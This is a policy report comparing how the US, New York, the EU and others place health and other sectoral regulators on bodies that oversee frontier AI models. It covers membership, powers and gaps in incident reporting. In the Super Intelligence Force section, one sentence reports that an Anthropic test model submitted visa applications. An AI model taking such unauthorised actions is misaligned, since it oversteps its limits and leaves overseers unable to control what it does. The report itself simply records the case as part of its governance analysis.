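# Sectoral Regulators on Frontier AI Oversight Bodies: Membership, Powers and Trade-offs

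## Frontier models, sectoral regulators and oversight bodies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, for example more than 10^26 operations. Governments have begun to set up oversight bodies, which are public bodies that test frontier models, supervise their developers or coordinate policy on them. Only some of these bodies can issue binding orders.

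Medicine, banking, aviation and many other fields that use AI already have their own regulators, who know the hazards of their field. But their legal powers cover only the products and firms in that field, and a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one field. Should these sectoral regulators sit on the new oversight bodies, and what powers should they have there? Health authorities are a good test case because hospitals use frontier models widely and mistakes there can injure people.

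### One model under many products

Companies that train frontier models also sell access to them, and other organisations build products on top. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, describes this pattern in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers. Developers typically create a "foundation model", the agency's term for a model that can serve many tasks, without a specific product in mind, and other firms then adapt it to many applications. In FDA's example, a tool that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image could use the same foundation model as a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.

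American hospitals now work this way with several developers' models. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a secure workspace for hospital staff that ran on its GPT-5.2 models. *Why hospitals are betting on ChatGPT for Healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that AdventHealth, a Florida hospital group, was piloting it to review patients' charts after discharge and to prepare teaching cases for trainee doctors. Banner Health, a 33-hospital system based in Phoenix, offered its 55,000-plus employees a private chatbot that runs on Anthropic's Claude. An early use, according to Becker's *Why Anthropic is targeting health systems with Claude*, was summarising cancer records, which can fill hundreds of pages and take staff about eight hours per patient to summarise by hand. At Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, an agent on Google's Gemini platform helps nurses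 in neonatal intensive care find current best practice, as Becker's *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* noted.

Banks began fitting general AI models to their own rules before hospitals did, according to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks' Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026). Public services also use AI. Mondaq's *May 2026 Health Policy Update* (2026) reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has widened its staff's access to generative AI tools, and that it announced in May 2026 that AI would review the annual audits of federally funded health programmes in all 50 states.

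When many products are built on the same model, a flaw in the model can appear in all of them, and fixing one product does not fix the others. Action against the model also affects every product, and disabling it cuts off hospitals as well as attackers. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026.

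### Model, system and use

Under the EU AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system, but it becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, which distinguishes the two in engineering terms. It defines the model, for the neural networks in use today, as the trained parameters (the numbers a network learns) and the architecture, and the system as the model plus additional components, including the interface that processes inputs and outputs.

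A use, as distinct from a model or a system, is the task somebody gives the system in a particular place, with particular people relying on the result. At AdventHealth, GPT-5.2 is the model, ChatGPT for Healthcare is the system and chart review is a use.

The distinction between an AI model and the system built on it has already determined who is held responsible for harm. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. It did not blame the underlying model, because it found that the app's own components had drawn the material out. In 2023, the Italian data protection authority barred ChatGPT from Italy over the personal data used to train the model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The problem lay in the model, but as Sun and colleagues point out, the remedy applied to the service, and the data may have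 stayed embedded in the model. They also found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms, against 43 of a model. Regulators have put far more effort into defining systems than models, which suggests that more such disputes will come.

Health law turns above all on use. A product is a medical device in the United States if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other criteria. FDA therefore places generative AI products on a spectrum:

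- A tool for training doctors, or for a hospital's administration alone, is probably not a device.
- A tool that generates health reminders for people with a chronic disease may be a device, but one so low in risk that the agency may choose not to enforce its requirements.
- A tool that gives a patient a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation is a device and a focus of the agency's oversight.

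All of these could run on the same model. A bigger problem for the regulator is that a product can move along the spectrum without anyone deciding that it should. The FDA gives the example of software that is meant to summarise a consultation but could add a diagnosis the doctor never made.

In August 2026 FDA returned to the subject with a discussion paper that grades risk by how far a product directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output would do. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), observed that the paper does not help developers determine whether a given function is a device in the first place. This matters for oversight bodies because FDA's device powers do not cover health uses outside the device definition. The Progressive's opinion article *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk*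 (2026) puts many mental health chatbots outside that definition because they are offered to the public as "wellness" tools.

### Kinds of public authority

A sectoral regulator is a public authority with legal powers over one field. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates road vehicles. An Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compared the agency's work with the government's AI testing. The agency crash-tests cars with dummies aboard, publishes the results and sets national safety standards.

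A cross-sector regulator polices one kind of conduct or harm across industries. Examples include the Italian data protection authority and the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The Commission's work extends to health companies, and in 2024 it strengthened the duty of health apps outside the main medical privacy law to notify people of data breaches. Government departments are led by a minister or secretary, set policy, control budgets and usually contain several agencies. Research funders have money and expertise, but as funders they have no power over anybody's product.

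"Health" on a membership list can refer to bodies with very different roles. In the United States, HHS is a department that contains several agencies. Among them, FDA regulates products. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) protects public health, chiefly by tracking disease, investigating outbreaks and advising on prevention. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mainly funds and conducts research.

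Giving one of these bodies a seat does not bring in the powers of another. NIH cannot take a medical device off the market, and FDA does not run the country's disease surveillance. A seat for HHS itself is less clear-cut, because the statutes give many of FDA's powers to the HHS secretary, who delegates them to the agency. But a policy official from the department does not exercise those powers by attending a meeting, and may not have the reviewers who understand the product.

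Through a current research programme, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a funder inside HHS, wants to pay for AI agents that could do "essentially everything a clinician can do over the phone", and in time prescribe new medicines. According to TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push*, the programme aims to produce a system with FDA approval. One part of HHS would therefore finance a product that another part, the FDA, would have to judge. When HHS asked the public how it should encourage AI in clinical care, it received more than 7,300 comments, and the first theme its leaders drew from them was a wish for more coordination inside the department. A single HHS representative would bring this internal coordination problem to an oversight body.

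### What oversight bodies do

The right members depend on the body's functions, and six recur.

| Function | The work | What a health authority would need to bring |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Probing a model for dangerous abilities and failures before the public can use it | Scientists who can design tests and interpret the results |
| Setting standards | Deciding what developers must measure, document or guard against | Knowledge of what counts as adequate evidence in clinical use |
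| Receiving incident reports | Collecting accounts of failure and harm, and spotting patterns | Reporting channels from hospitals, device makers and public health agencies |
| Supervising audits | Checking that auditors examine the right things and report honestly | Inspectors who know the field's records and quality systems |
| Ordering withdrawal | Taking a model or system out of use | Legal power over the product, and knowledge of what patients lose without it |
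| Coordinating policy | Keeping departments from issuing conflicting rules | Officials who can commit their department |

Membership that suits one of these jobs can be nearly useless for another. In November 2024 the US Department of Commerce's AI testing institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Its members jointly develop evaluation methods, assess national security risks and conduct red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists NIH as the initial member from the health department. That choice makes sense for this work because testing whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen requires biologists more than device reviewers. NIH would be the wrong health member if the taskforce instead had to receive complaints about clinical assistants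 or order one out of use.

But a body can have more influence than its formal functions suggest. Eastland and Cook reported that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the US government's request before releasing it, although federal review of new models was officially voluntary at the time. If a test result can lead to such a request, the members who design the test have a say in what reaches hospitals, whatever formal powers the charter gives them. This is a reason to take membership seriously even on a body that only tests models.

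### The gap between product and model

Suppose a hospital offers patients an assistant, cleared by FDA as a medical device, that tells them how urgently they need care. The assistant runs on a frontier developer's model. After the developer updates the model, the assistant starts telling some people with symptoms of a heart attack to wait until morning. FDA can act against the assistant, but neither the agency nor the assistant's maker may be able to see what changed in the model. A government body that tests frontier models may have examined the new version, but it tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks and pathogens, and hospitals don't report problems to it.

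The weaknesses in this hypothetical hospital example are real. Applied Clinical Trials noted in *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the developer of a third-party model, rather than the device manufacturer, may be the one who changes it. MedTech Dive reported that both device makers and FDA could struggle to understand how such a model works. The Progressive cites a 2026 study in which a large language model underrated the urgency of 52 percent of medical emergencies in a structured test. One test of one model cannot establish an error rate for hospital products, but it suggests that the error in the example is an ordinary one.

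Under FDA's long-standing rule for bought-in software, the device maker gives up control of the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety. The August 2026 discussion paper takes a similar approach. The agency would evaluate the final device as patients or clinicians encounter it, "not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reported that the agency had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, most of them without generative AI.

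As a partial remedy, the same paper suggests that model developers could send FDA a confidential file on a model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failure modes and the developer's commitments about updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), stresses that the file would not clear the model for any medical use. It would also be voluntary, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is explicitly not guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it. Even if every developer took part, the files would only inform FDA about models. The people who test models would still need a separate way to learn what happens to patients.

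### Four basic arrangements

Governments can divide the work in four basic ways:

- Sectoral regulators alone: each regulator handles frontier models as they turn up in the products of its own field, and nobody has charge of the model itself.
- One central regulator: a single authority vets frontier models on behalf of every field.
- A small security-led body: a few defence, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies examine models for threats to the nation.
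- A central body with sectoral members: one institution leads on the model, and regulators or other authorities from particular fields take part in its work.

The United States had parts of several of these approaches in 2026. The FDA's handling of medical devices is sectoral. An executive order of June 2026 set up a security-led process. The Treasury, the Department of War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the NSA decides which models to cover. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", but the order rules out mandatory licensing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) lists no health authority among the agencies involved.

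By July the administration was also considering a central regulator similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-run body that regulates American brokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. That plan was still under deliberation when Eastland and Cook described it. TRAINS comes closest to a central body with sectoral members, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. The agencies pool expertise and testing infrastructure, but each keeps its own legal powers.

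## Who sits on the United States bodies

By December 2026 the United States government had three arrangements for overseeing frontier models. The TRAINS Taskforce, which tests models for national security risks, has a known health member. No health member has been named for the review process that President Trump ordered in June 2026, and press accounts of the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced in October, do not mention one. New York State has passed a law to create its own office inside its financial regulator.

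| Body | Members | Health representation | Functions | Binding powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS Taskforce | Commerce's AI testing centre (chair), Defense with the NSA, Energy, Homeland Security, NIH; more than ten agencies by May 2026 | NIH, a research funder | Joint model testing and risk assessment for national security and public safety | None of its own | At work since November 2024 |
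| Review process under the June 2026 order | Treasury, NSA and CISA lead; White House offices and NIST advise | None named | Classified cyber benchmark, early access to models, clearinghouse for software flaws | None over developers, who take part by choice | Order signed 2 June 2026; framework still unpublished in September |
| Super Intelligence Force | Director of National Intelligence (chair), leaders from the FTC, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, the Vice President, the Defense Secretary and others | None reported | Coordination of federal AI policy; 120-day review of risks | None announced | Charter in place since 15 October 2026 |
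| New York's RAISE Act office | Part of the state's Department of Financial Services | None named | Assessment of large developers, with yearly reports | State law binds developers; the attorney general can sue | Law takes effect 1 January 2027 |

None of the three federal bodies can stop a developer from releasing a model. Anthropic disabled models in June 2026 under pressure from export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes that approach from the June order. A health authority with a seat on one of these bodies could shape tests and advice but could not use the seat to take a model off the market.

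Each body's subject explains much of its membership. TRAINS covers biological threats and includes NIH. The June order defines the models it covers only by their cyber abilities, and its lead agencies include the NSA and CISA. The Force's membership is harder to explain this way, because its agenda includes biosecurity but its reported members include no health official. Officials have given general reasons for setting up these bodies but have seldom said why they chose a particular member, so the link between mandate and membership is usually an inference.

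### TRAINS and its health member

The Department of Commerce formed TRAINS on 20 November 2024, in line with a national security memorandum on AI from the Biden White House. Commerce's AI testing institute took the chair. The other founding members were:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Department of Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
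- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- NIH, from the health department.

NIST said each agency was included because it would lend its expertise, technical infrastructure and resources. It gave no separate reason for including NIH, but the subjects listed in the announcement closely match the members. Radiological and nuclear security fits Energy, whose laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design the country's nuclear weapons. Cybersecurity fits the NSA and CISA, and conventional military capabilities fit Defense. Chemical and biological security is the only listed subject on which NIH has much to offer, so biology is very probably why NIH is a member.

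NIH is not the only source of expertise in biology. The Department of Energy's copy of the NIST announcement lists the ten laboratories, and several of them, including Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, do biosecurity research and can handle classified work. If a government only wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a pathogen, it could ask those laboratories without involving the health department. A health authority that wants a secure place on a testing body therefore needs to offer something the laboratories lack, such as CDC's experience of real outbreaks or FDA's knowledge of products in clinical use, but NIST named neither agency among the founders.

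Membership has grown from six participants in the first announcement, which listed the NSA separately from Defense, to more than ten by May 2026. NIST published the new total without naming the new members, so FDA or CDC may have joined. According to the founding announcement, more agencies were expected to join. Commerce set the membership by announcement, so it can easily add or drop members.

Commerce renamed the institute that serves as chair the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety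 Are Reporting* (2026), the centre still had no permanent head in November, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and it had stopped publishing its research.

When the centre published its findings, a health regulator outside the TRAINS taskforce could read at least some of what the testers had learned. Now that it has stopped, an agency probably has to be on the taskforce, or on good terms with a member, to hear about a new model's weaknesses.

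### A cyber process led by Treasury, the NSA and CISA

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigns the lead role in its work on frontier models to Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Department of War) and CISA (acting for Homeland Security). They consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant, and Commerce, which takes part through NIST. The order does not mention HHS or any of its agencies.

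A model that reaches a set threshold on the classified cyber benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant and CISA, as well as others in the Department of War. Developers take part voluntarily at every step. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together.

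Commerce has a say in designing this process but is not among the officials whom the NSA's director must consult on coverage. Anything NIH contributes to TRAINS could influence the review only if the taskforce passed it to NIST and NIST passed it to the lead agencies. The lead agencies could also invite HHS to take part, since the order has them work "in coordination with other agencies, as appropriate", but they are not obliged to.

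The benchmark is a bigger obstacle. Only cyber ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review. Adding a health official would not change that unless the benchmark also changed. The benchmark's focus on cyber ability is also why a body with a wider job cannot simply copy the order's membership list.

In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House justified the cyber focus by arguing that growing AI capabilities raise new cyber and national security concerns, and that government and industry must work together to protect critical infrastructure. This explains the inclusion of the NSA and CISA, but not Treasury. Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, read the order as moving both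 the NSA and Treasury into central oversight roles, which they call a notable shift for an administration that had preferred to leave AI almost entirely alone.

Treasury probably has a leading role because banks are obvious targets for hackers using AI, and it is the federal lead for protecting the financial sector's infrastructure. But HHS has the same role for hospitals and public health, and criminals have been attacking hospital computer systems for years. The order lists rural hospitals, along with community banks and local utilities, among the operators that should get better cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it does not include HHS among the leaders. Security agencies come first in a cyber mandate, but this order also gives a leading role to Treasury, which is responsible for a civilian sector, and the case for including HHS on the same grounds is about as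 good.

The absence could matter soonest in the order's clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Treasury leads that as well, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Hospitals run infusion pumps, scanners and monitors whose software FDA regulates and whose patches usually have to come from the manufacturer. Anyone deciding which flaws to fix first would want to know which ones affect machines that keep patients alive. The order invites operators of critical infrastructure to collaborate with the clearinghouse, so a hospital group might supply that knowledge voluntarily. In July 2026 the White House (2026) also launched Gold Eagle, an initiative with a similar purpose, in which government and industry jointly identify and prioritise cyber risks.

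It is uncertain how well any of this will work. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that the review will have gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the time allowed is too short. The lead agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish it. Without the framework, outsiders could not tell whether the lead agencies had invited HHS or anyone else.

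The order leaves intact the authority that existing law gives to any department, including HHS. FDA can therefore still act against a medical device built on a covered model, whether or not the NSA has examined that model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, and an executive order of 29 September made the term official. According to MeriTalk, the Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

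Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives the membership in the reported charter:

- Chair: Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence.
- Vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce.
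- Other members: Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.
- Outside participants: David Sacks, who previously held the role of AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

None of these people is a health official. The list is partial, since the newspaper describes Vance and Hegseth as "among" the members, and the White House had released little about the Force when the article appeared. HHS may have an unreported seat, but it isn't one of the leaders or one of the agencies the Force will reportedly coordinate with, which include the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the FTC.

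Ferguson is the only one of the four leaders who runs a regulator, and his agency works across sectors. The FTC can act against a wellness chatbot that deceives its users, even if the chatbot falls outside FDA's definition of a medical device, but it has no authority to decide whether a clinical product is safe enough to sell. The administration has not explained why it chose these four offices. Kupor may have been included because the June order directed his office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, or because he was previously a technology investor. On a body this small, a President may choose members at least as much because he trusts them as because of the departments they lead.

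The Force adopted its charter on 15 October at its first official meeting. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started a 120-day window, which would end around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting the Force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. That report is to assess risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
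- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
- control of models and accountability for them.

The Force's own report goes to Trump and Wiles. Its scope is wider and, according to Hindustan Times, covers AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. The Force will reportedly look at financial services, energy infrastructure, transportation, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. The reported list omits health care, although a serious biological attack would affect emergency rooms before most other places.

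Although part of the Force's mandate is biological, no health body appears to have joined it. The Force has sent the biological question to a panel of presidential advisers, who can collect expert opinion without any department joining the Force. This may be enough for a report on whether models make biological weapons easier to build. It is a weaker arrangement for deciding what to do next, because CDC and other parts of HHS would be responsible for carrying out recommendations on disease surveillance or hospital readiness that they had no acknowledged part in writing.

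Some of the work has gone to individual leaders. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI chief executives signed in September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders then told companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification.

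Michael's system is the closest thing in these federal plans to a national channel for incident reports, but its named categories all concern security. A model update that made clinical assistants miss heart attacks would be neither a breach nor a jailbreak, though it might count among the "other" problems. A health member could press for a category covering harm to patients and identify which reports FDA already receives, so that companies would not have to file them twice.

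The Force's authority is unclear. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained, in MeriTalk's account, that nobody yet knew what powers the role carried or whether it included setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models. The first meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules, Stan noted, citing a Bloomberg report based on a White House account. The charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security incidents, which suggests that no general legal duty backed the warning to companies. Among House Democrats, Lori Trahan said the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would deliver concrete protections or only publicity.

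Meanwhile, the companies are moving ahead under the accord. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reported in December, after a meeting between the companies and the government, that the companies had promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee that will assess compliance with the accord to meet by 31 January 2027. If they keep to those dates, auditors will be at work before the Force delivers its report. A health authority with views on what the auditors should examine has very little time to express them and no reported seat from which to do so.

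A department can have a formal link to the Force without being a member. The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force through a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a group that includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. One of the group's jobs is to serve as the department's main point of contact with the Force. HHS could do the same, with one contact for FDA, CDC and NIH. That would also address the coordination problem inside the department, though the Force could still make decisions without considering HHS's views.

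### Bills and proposals

Members of Congress have proposed more explicit plans for sectoral membership. The clearest is S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to guard against extreme risks from frontier models, above all the risk that they could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The bill named eight agencies, including HHS, for the office to coordinate with, and would have required each to lend the office at least one official for at least a year.

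This detailee rule guarantees only eight people, but it would give health a more reliable presence than a seat on a committee that meets every few months. A detailee works in the office, sees drafts early and knows whom to call at their home agency. A year is also long enough to learn how model testing works, and the official would take that knowledge back to HHS.

The rule places the obligation on HHS as a department, so it does not specify which health authority takes part. HHS could send a virologist, a device reviewer or a policy official, each useful for different work. The bill's focus on weapons suggests that HHS would probably choose a specialist in biological threats, but the office would then have nobody who understands clinical products unless HHS sent a second person. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

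S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy, rather than a board of agencies, run an evaluation programme for the most advanced systems. Developers would have to take part before deployment or face heavy daily fines. Energy is a sensible choice for classified testing because its laboratories have computing power and long experience with dangerous technologies. HHS would probably have a say only if Energy chose to consult it. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

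The House Science Committee's 2026 bill concerns the AI centre in Commerce. It matters to sectoral members partly because the centre chairs TRAINS, the one federal body with a known health member. A statute that gave the centre secure funding and a permanent place would strengthen TRAINS, even if it did nothing else for health authorities. It would not by itself protect NIH's seat, which depends on a list that Commerce controls. A law could protect the seat by naming the member agencies, as S. 5616 did.

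Other proposals focus on what developers must do. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing. The FRONTIER Act would add audits and emergency orders. Membership matters much more once a body has powers like these, because a decision made without a sector's regulator could disrupt services in that sector.

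In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, whose members are the brokerage firms it regulates. The administration was considering something similar that month. If an AI version copied FINRA's structure, its members would be developers, and no government department would be a member in the ordinary sense. Health authorities would have to seek influence through seats for public representatives, a right to comment on draft standards or a share in the outside oversight.

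The last of these makes the comparison with finance difficult. Brokers work in one industry, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can oversee their standards body on its own. The developers' models run in hospitals, banks and aircraft factories, and no existing regulator covers all three. Hassabis's idea therefore needs either a new overseer or an agreement among several existing regulators, and such an agreement would reopen the dispute over sectoral seats at the level of the overseer.

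### New York's office in a financial regulator

New York has placed its frontier AI office inside an existing sectoral regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which oversees the state's banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature had agreed to this in amendments to the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by the time she signed it in December 2025. The office will assess large frontier developers and publish yearly reports. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and the attorney general can seek penalties from those that break the law.

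A host has more influence than a member because it hires the staff, sets the routines and decides which incidents deserve attention first. The Department of Financial Services has examiners who are used to questioning large firms, and it has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers since 2017. Those are plausible reasons for choosing it as host, though they are inferred from the department's work. Its knowledge of health care is limited. It supervises health insurers but does not inspect hospitals or judge clinical products, so it would need help from the state's Department of Health or from FDA with incidents that injure patients.

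Financial regulation also influences much of the thinking in Washington. Treasury shares the lead under the June order, FINRA is the model for Hassabis and some officials, and Clayton has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk, as Hindustan Times reported. One likely reason is that bank supervisors oversee whole firms year after year, while the FDA mostly judges one product at a time. In this respect, a frontier developer looks more like a bank than a new drug. Health regulators know more about what happens when a product fails a patient, and New York's office will have to find that knowledge outside its own department.

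## Who sits on bodies in the EU, Britain and other countries

The European Union has a binding law on frontier models, the AI Act, while federal bodies in Washington have none. The Act makes many health product regulators enforcers of AI rules but reserves no seat for them on the board that advises on the law. Ireland has built its national system almost entirely out of existing regulators, so it shows in detail what a health authority gets from this arrangement. Britain tests frontier models without any special law. India and Brazil each plan a coordinating body that works with sectoral regulators.

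### Models in Brussels, products in the member states

Frontier models come under the AI Act's rules for "general-purpose AI models". The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 common in American laws. Three kinds of public body share the work:

- The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that develop the models. It can evaluate a model and, if necessary, have it restricted or recalled.
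- The AI Board, made up of the member states, advises the Commission and national governments.
- National authorities supervise most AI systems.

The AI Office has monitoring and enforcement powers, while the Board only advises and assists, according to *Governance*, a summary by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

Health regulators usually get their role in this system through product law. Medical devices already have their own EU safety rules, and by default the authority that enforces those rules also supervises AI in devices. The AI Act calls this body a market surveillance authority, meaning one that checks products on the market and can order their removal. A health product regulator can therefore enforce the Act against a device without having authority over the model inside it.

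That job does not bring a place on the Board either. The European Commission's *Article 65*, an online copy of the Act's text as amended in July 2026, gives each member state one representative, who serves for three years and can be reappointed once. The representative is the country's single contact with the Board and must have the authority to help its regulators apply the law consistently. A ministry or a national coordinator fits that description best. A government could send somebody from its health regulator, but that person would also have to speak for the regulators of banks, toys and lifts.

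Only the member states vote on the Board. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it has a fair amount of influence because it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The European Data Protection Supervisor is a permanent observer, whereas health authorities attend only when the Board invites them for an issue relevant to them. This works well enough when the agenda includes medical devices. But a change in how developers must test their models could affect hospitals just as much without looking like a health matter, and the Board may not think to invite a health authority.

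The European Commission lists ten meetings of the Board, the first in September 2024 and the tenth dated 18 November 2026. The Board has already advised on frontier models. In August 2025 the Commission and the Board confirmed that a voluntary code of practice was adequate for model developers to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter covers, among other dangers, models that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Public health agencies would have to respond to an attack with such a weapon, but their influence on the Board's view depended on whether their government's representative consulted them.

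The Act also provides for an advisory forum of companies, academics and civil society groups. In the version adopted in 2024, the only permanent members were the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity and three standards organisations, so the European Medicines Agency had no permanent seat.

### What the Board's sub-groups add

Much of the practical contact between regulators happens in the Board's sub-groups. Article 65 requires two standing sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities. A notifying authority approves and monitors "notified bodies", the organisations, often private companies, that certify riskier products before sale. A health product regulator may do both jobs and so have access to both sub-groups. There it can compare cases with its counterparts abroad and with regulators of other products, which would help if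 the same model caused problems in a medical device and a toy.

The Board can create further sub-groups, and one of them deals with the overlap between the AI Act and the EU's two laws on medical devices and diagnostic tests. This sub-group wrote answers to common questions with a formation of the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national device experts that existed long before the AI Act. *Data and Digital*, a briefing from the law firm Arthur Cox, identifies the document as MDCG 2025-6. The Board and the Coordination Group both endorsed it, and the Commission plans to keep updating it.

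This joint paper is the clearest case of health regulators influencing the Board's work. They contributed through an established committee because the question was about their own law. But the paper explains how two sets of product rules apply together. It gives device regulators no role in testing models or deciding what developers must report, and a sub-group on device law would be an odd place to raise those subjects.

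### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The Office also gained authority over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

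There are exceptions for products under the EU's listed safety laws (including medical devices), for certain other high-risk systems, and for AI in law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that national authorities supervise all of these.

The effect on health is easiest to follow with four products that all run on one model:

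- The model developer's own general chatbot answers questions about symptoms but is not a medical device. The AI Office supervises it.
- The same developer sells a triage assistant as a medical device. National authorities supervise it, because of the exception for product law.
- Another company builds a triage assistant on the model and sells it as a medical device. National authorities supervise this one too.
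- Another company builds a wellness chatbot on the model, and it is not a medical device. It normally falls to a national authority, though not necessarily one that knows anything about health.

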